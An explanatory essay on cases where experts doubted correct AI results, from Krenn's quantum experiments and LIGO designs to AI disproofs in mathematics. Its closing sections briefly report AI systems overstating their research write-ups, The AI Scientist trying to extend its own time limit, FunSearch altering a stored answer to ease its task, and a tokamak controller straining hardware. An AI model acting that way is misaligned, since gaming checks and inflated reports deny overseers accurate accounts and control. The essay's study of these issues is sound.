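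In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika, a Google executive, asks whether a single flash of creativity like move 37 could show that AI had reached general intelligence. Hassabis answers that he would want several examples, such as new physics or a conjecture that mathematicians agree is important, as well as systematic tests for flaws. He proposes, as one test, training a system only on what people knew by 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says current systems would clearly fail.

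Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has used the move in a similar way. *Greg Brockman on Move 37* (TBPN Digest, 2025), a summary of an interview, reports that he described the next frontier as AI finding insights that people would not have conceived. He expected models to solve hard problems in coding, materials science and medicine within a year. The summary distinguishes such conceptual leaps from faster work, such as using AI to solve a three-month problem in twenty minutes.

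Hassabis and Brockman both describe novelty. Neither requires that experts first reject the result, although Karpathy's definition comes closer by asking for brilliance that experts fail to see. A discovery could therefore fulfil the hope without repeating what happened to Fan Hui in Seoul. A result counts as a repeat only if experts saw the output and called it wrong, and an outcome check later showed that it was right.

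| Result | Did an expert call the output wrong? | What supports the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-dimensional entanglement | Yes, the programmer suspected a bug | Mathematical analysis and related experiments |
| A new design for entanglement swapping | Yes, the same physicist | Mathematical analysis and a direct experiment |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | Nearly | Simulation |
| AlphaDev's sorting shortcut | No known case | Testing every possible order |
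| AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication | No known case | Algebra |
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | No, but experts had doubted the approach | A proof that mathematicians checked |
| Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture | No known case | A short calculation and machine-checked proofs |

### Quantum experiments that looked impossible

Two photons (particles of light) are entangled if they share one quantum state, so that measuring one immediately fixes what measuring the other will show. Krenn uses colours to explain the dimension of the entanglement. If the photons always turn out either both red or both green, the entanglement has two dimensions, and if they can also both turn out blue, it has three.

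*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015) introduced Krenn's first program, MELVIN. It assembled virtual experiments at random from ordinary laboratory parts, such as lasers, crystals and beam splitters, and calculated the quantum state each would produce. MELVIN added useful arrangements to its set of parts for possible use in larger designs. In late 2013, Krenn and colleagues had spent weeks trying and failing to design an experiment for one particular three-photon state. MELVIN found one within hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*.

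In a later search, Krenn gave MELVIN two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. Combining the three possibilities for one pair with the three for the other gives nine, so he thought nine dimensions was the limit. MELVIN reported a state with ten. Krenn told Scientific American that his first thought was, "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist."

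The program's result was correct. The limit was wrong because Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In MELVIN's arrangement, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, and their paths overlapped so that nothing at the detectors could reveal which crystal they had come from. In quantum mechanics, indistinguishable possibilities combine into a single state, so the crystal of origin supplied extra entanglement that Krenn hadn't counted.

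Leonard Mandel's group at the University of Rochester had used this trick in a simpler experiment in 1991, but Krenn didn't know about that work, and nobody had applied the trick to complex entanglement. Once Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, understood the design, they could extend the idea by hand. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that none of the resulting paper's co-authors had invented its central idea. A Chinese team later tested the principle, though not the original ten-dimensional state, by building a related four-crystal arrangement on a chip and collecting data for more than 16 hours.

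It's unclear how long Krenn doubted the result. In the account he gave Dharna and colleagues, he set the task in March 2014, saw the answer a week later and understood it after a few days of discussion. According to Scientific American, he was puzzling over the printouts in a Vienna café in early 2016. His suspicion was reasonable, since programmers find real bugs far more often than physics they have overlooked. The commentators who thought someone had misplaced AlphaGo's stone made a similar judgement.

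Trying to understand MELVIN also led Krenn's team to a better program. The team counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers under graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. The team could then write experiments as graphs, and its later program PyTheus searches for designs in this form. It starts with a graph that contains every possible experiment of a given size, measures how far the graph's output is from the desired quantum state, and adjusts the graph until the difference disappears.

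PyTheus produced the closest scientific parallel to move 37. Krenn's student Soren Arlt used it to look for the best way to do entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never interacted. The standard design, which Zeilinger and colleagues proposed in 1993, starts with two entangled pairs. A joint operation on one photon from each pair then entangles the other two. PyTheus's design looked nothing like this. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

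The program's design drew on a different area, the study of interference between several photons, and was simpler than Zeilinger's. Krenn's team confirmed by a separate mathematical analysis that it should work. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and found that it worked.

This case passes all three tests, and its outcome check is better than the one for move 37 because the Nanjing experiment tested the disputed design alone, whereas AlphaGo's win tested all of its moves together. An independent laboratory supplied the evidence that the design works, but the account of an expert rejecting it comes from that expert's own recollection, as with Fan Hui.

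Krenn and Champion (2026) write that their programs have found setups no human physicist could find, and that laboratories have built many of them. But these successes are a biased sample, like the famous game moves, so we can't tell from Krenn's two stories how often physicists are mistaken when they think such a program is wrong.

### A strange detector and a strained reactor

Gravitational waves are ripples in space from violent events such as black hole collisions. The American observatory LIGO detects them with laser beams that travel along two four-kilometre arms, whose lengths change by less than the width of a proton when a wave passes. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for better detector layouts. Because even ten optical parts can form more than 100 million layouts, they built a virtual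 grid of mirrors and beam splitters, with up to 463 adjustable numbers that let it imitate many layouts. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, their program had found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned LIGO upgrade.

Before comparing the designs, Krenn and colleagues tuned more than 50 settings of Voyager for each kind of signal, so a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. For the signals that should follow a collision between neutron stars, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. A detector that sensitive can register the same event 4.1 times as far away, so it covers 4.1³, or about 69, times as much space and should detect about 69 times as many events.

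Rana Adhikari, who had led the team that optimized LIGO, found the program's early designs incomprehensible. He told Quanta Magazine that if a student had brought him one, he would have called it ridiculous. But he could see that the designs were effective, so he didn't reject them. After months of work, his team found that the program had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before reaching the detector. The ring probably reduced quantum noise using ideas that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known of this technique.

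The detectors don't fully pass any of the three tests. Adhikari said only what he would have told a student, and the evidence for the designs comes from a simulation. A search program can exploit whatever a simulator leaves out. Krenn and colleagues calculated each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies because using fewer often led to pathological solutions. They also penalized designs that would put unreasonable amounts of light through their parts. These precautions make the results more credible, but only a working detector could show that the simulator had missed nothing important.

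Even a real experiment can leave out something the experts know, as a nuclear fusion project shows. A tokamak uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller for one, working with physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center who had spent years perfecting conventional controllers. The new controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists hadn't thought possible. But it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine.

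The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they feared it would eventually break the tokamak. They were right to object even though the strategy had worked, because the experiment measured whether the plasma stayed stable, and they also cared about the condition of the machine. Dharna and colleagues report that the team barred the controller from using the coils the strategy had used and retrained it, and it still controlled the plasma. The team gave up little by overruling the strategy, as anyone overruling move 37 would have.

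### Shortcuts in computer code

DeepMind compared a result to move 37 in its 2023 announcement of AlphaDev, a program that learned by reinforcement learning to write sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. DeepMind said that one of AlphaDev's steps looked like a mistake but was a shortcut. When sorting three numbers, A, B and C, the usual routine at one point finds the smallest of all three, while AlphaDev's finds only the smaller of A and B. On its own, this step would be an error, because C might be the smallest. But an earlier instruction has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's routine can safely skip C and save an instruction.

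A programmer who saw only that line might well have called it a bug, but DeepMind was describing how the step looks and did not report that an expert had rejected it. A mistaken objection couldn't have lasted long, because three different numbers can arrive in only six orders and anyone can run the routine on all six.

AlphaEvolve's result in 2025 was even easier to check. The schoolbook method of multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48, for matrices of complex numbers. The saving grows when a program applies the method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. The number of multiplications for matrices with *n* rows then grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. Anyone can check the procedure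 by expanding its formulas to see whether they give the right product. Hassabis's "Move 37 moment" was therefore a result that researchers had missed, and there is no sign that they had seen it and misjudged it.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős showed that a grid with a carefully chosen scale gives about *n* to the power 1 + C/log log *n*, where C is a constant. The amount by which this exponent exceeds 1 shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that any such excess must shrink towards zero in every arrangement, and most experts agreed.

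In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. The model showed that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid can be described with complex numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced these with larger number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more pairs of points at unit distance. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof and recorded their reactions to it. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check the argument, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to one of the field's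 leading journals without hesitation.

Experts had misjudged where to look. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove it using number systems whose degree, a measure of their size, stayed within a limit. He considered letting the degree grow but found this "very scary", because such attempts are hard to think through and often fail. Sawin explains that the right path looked unpromising because the most natural method gives essentially the same result as Erdős's grid in any single number system, however large, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. The improvement appears only when the degree keeps growing while other quantities stay fixed.

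These doubts resemble the low prior probability that AlphaGo's policy network gave to move 37. The experts were estimating in advance what was worth trying, and they still recognized a good proof when they saw one.

Gowers suggests measuring how far a proof lies beyond the experts by the shortest series of hints that would let them reconstruct it. If the hints amount to *k* yes-or-no choices, or bits, the experts could in principle try all 2*ᵏ* combinations. Gowers therefore takes the difficulty to be roughly 2*ᵏ* + *t*, where *t* is the time they need to rebuild the proof from the hints. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample. Although this is a choice between two options, it is worth more than one bit to people who think a counterexample unlikely. For someone who put the chance at 5%, it would be worth log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. On the same scale, a move with a prior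 probability of one in ten thousand has a surprise of about 13 bits.

It seems to Gowers that the unit distance proof needed only a short series of hints, because many of its ideas were already in the literature. This also helps explain why experts reached a verdict quickly, since number theorists had the tools to follow every step and lacked only a reason to combine them in this way. Victor Wang adds that the simplified argument is only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

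Melanie Matchett Wood worries more about the opposite error, accepting a wrong proof from AI. She points out that the announcement of one correct proof doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are not ready for this.

### The Jacobian conjecture

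The Jacobian conjecture was about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches or shrinks small regions around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In the example, the determinant is always one, and the map that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes the first.

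In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a casual post on X (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). The counterexample is a map in three variables. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

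Checking such a counterexample requires calculating the determinant and finding two different inputs that the map sends to the same output, which shows that the map has no inverse. Proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, appeared on the day of the announcement. Ramos and colleagues verified the map separately in Isabelle, another proof checker.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A simple count shows how both can be true. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree five or less, have 168 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3¹⁶⁸, or about 10⁸⁰, maps to try, though a computer can test any one of them in a moment. An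 expert could have wrongly dismissed Alpöge's post, but only until someone checked the counterexample.

### Hundreds of results, quickly settled

These two disproofs are part of a much larger set of recent results. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the speed of checking does not depend on the results being counterexamples.

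Most of the other results are general proofs, which can take people months to read. Proof-checking software such as Lean makes verification faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 377 open problems, out of roughly 4,000 its model had attempted. OpenAI said that Lean had verified about half of the released solutions. The checking found no errors by the model in those proofs, though it exposed mistakes in the existing literature in a handful of cases.

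A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs, which they call normal for frontier mathematics. Together these are fewer than one in twenty of the results. Lean also can't check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so people have to.

Mathematicians may therefore know that a proof is right before any person understands it. The professionals in Seoul had the opposite problem, since they could see which move AlphaGo had played but couldn't tell whether it was good. Tao objects to publishing proofs in bulk for a different reason. He argues that solving problems traditionally also produced further ideas and follow-up work, and that collecting solutions at this scale leaves whole fields less fertile.

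Physicists had long assumed that a certain kind of interaction between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, never happens at the simplest level of calculation. In early 2026, OpenAI and a group of physicists showed that it does happen under special conditions. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) explains that, building on earlier human work, the physicists identified those conditions and calculated the first few cases by hand. GPT-5.2 then simplified the results and conjectured a general formula, and a second version of the model proved it after about 12 hours of reasoning. The physicists' assumption was wrong, but they hadn't used it to reject the model's answer, so this surprising result isn't a case of experts mistaking an AI's answer for an error.

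### Research that no quick test can settle

Hassabis tells Manyika that he looks for problems with a vast number of possible solutions, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear objective to maximize. A clear objective usually provides a way to score each answer. Laboratories that choose problems this way can therefore quickly establish the value of most of their results, which leaves experts little time to misjudge them.

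Some AI results can be checked sooner than others. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture, and a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum theory. The proof settles the conjecture, but a framework for quantum gravity can be mathematically consistent and still fail to describe the world, and physicists may wait decades for an experiment that could test it.

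Research on AI itself falls between these extremes, because experiments are possible but their results are easy to oversell. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which Epoch AI could see because it had the human method for comparison. A reader with only the write-ups would have overrated the work, which is the error Wood fears in mathematics.

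In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Those researchers were probably right to reject the work. They knew better than anyone where such a project could go wrong. An objection is also more likely to be right when the system often errs, and Epoch AI's results suggest that models still often fail at this kind of work. The researchers could still have been making Fan Hui's mistake, because they had their own answers to the questions and people may undervalue work that takes a different route from theirs. Two cases are too few to show how reliable such verdicts are.

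What would prove a rejection wrong depends on the reason for it:

- **If the reviewers thought a claim was false**, other researchers could repeat the experiment on new data and see whether the claim holds.
- **If they thought the evidence was too weak**, someone could run the missing experiments. A positive result would vindicate the claim, although the reviewers would still have been right about the original paper.
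- **If they thought the result was unimportant**, only its later influence could show otherwise, and that might take years.

A fair test would give reviewers a mix of papers by people and by AI systems, hide which were which, and have the reviewers record their reasons for accepting or rejecting each paper before anyone tried to replicate the findings. The replications would have to include the rejected papers. They would show how often reviewers reject AI results that hold up, and whether they reject sound human results as often.

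Reviewers can also be right to reject an AI's paper as shallow, yet may be wrong to dismiss its idea. The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning projects from idea to finished manuscript, wrote a paper on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly begins to handle new examples well. It proposed to study this by tracking the network's complexity. Dharna and colleagues report that human researchers published essentially the same idea months later, in more depth and with better execution.

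Automated research also needs checks that the system can't alter. Researchers noticed that when The AI Scientist's experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that has made mathematical discoveries by writing programs, once found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier, which its researchers also noticed.

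Nobody knows how many correct AI results experts have rejected, because people discover such a mistake only if someone later tests the result. Krenn needed only a few days of analysis to test the designs he doubted, and another laboratory thought one of them was worth building. Few people will spend money testing a result that reviewers have dismissed, so in fields where tests are slow and expensive, the mistake could go unnoticed for years.
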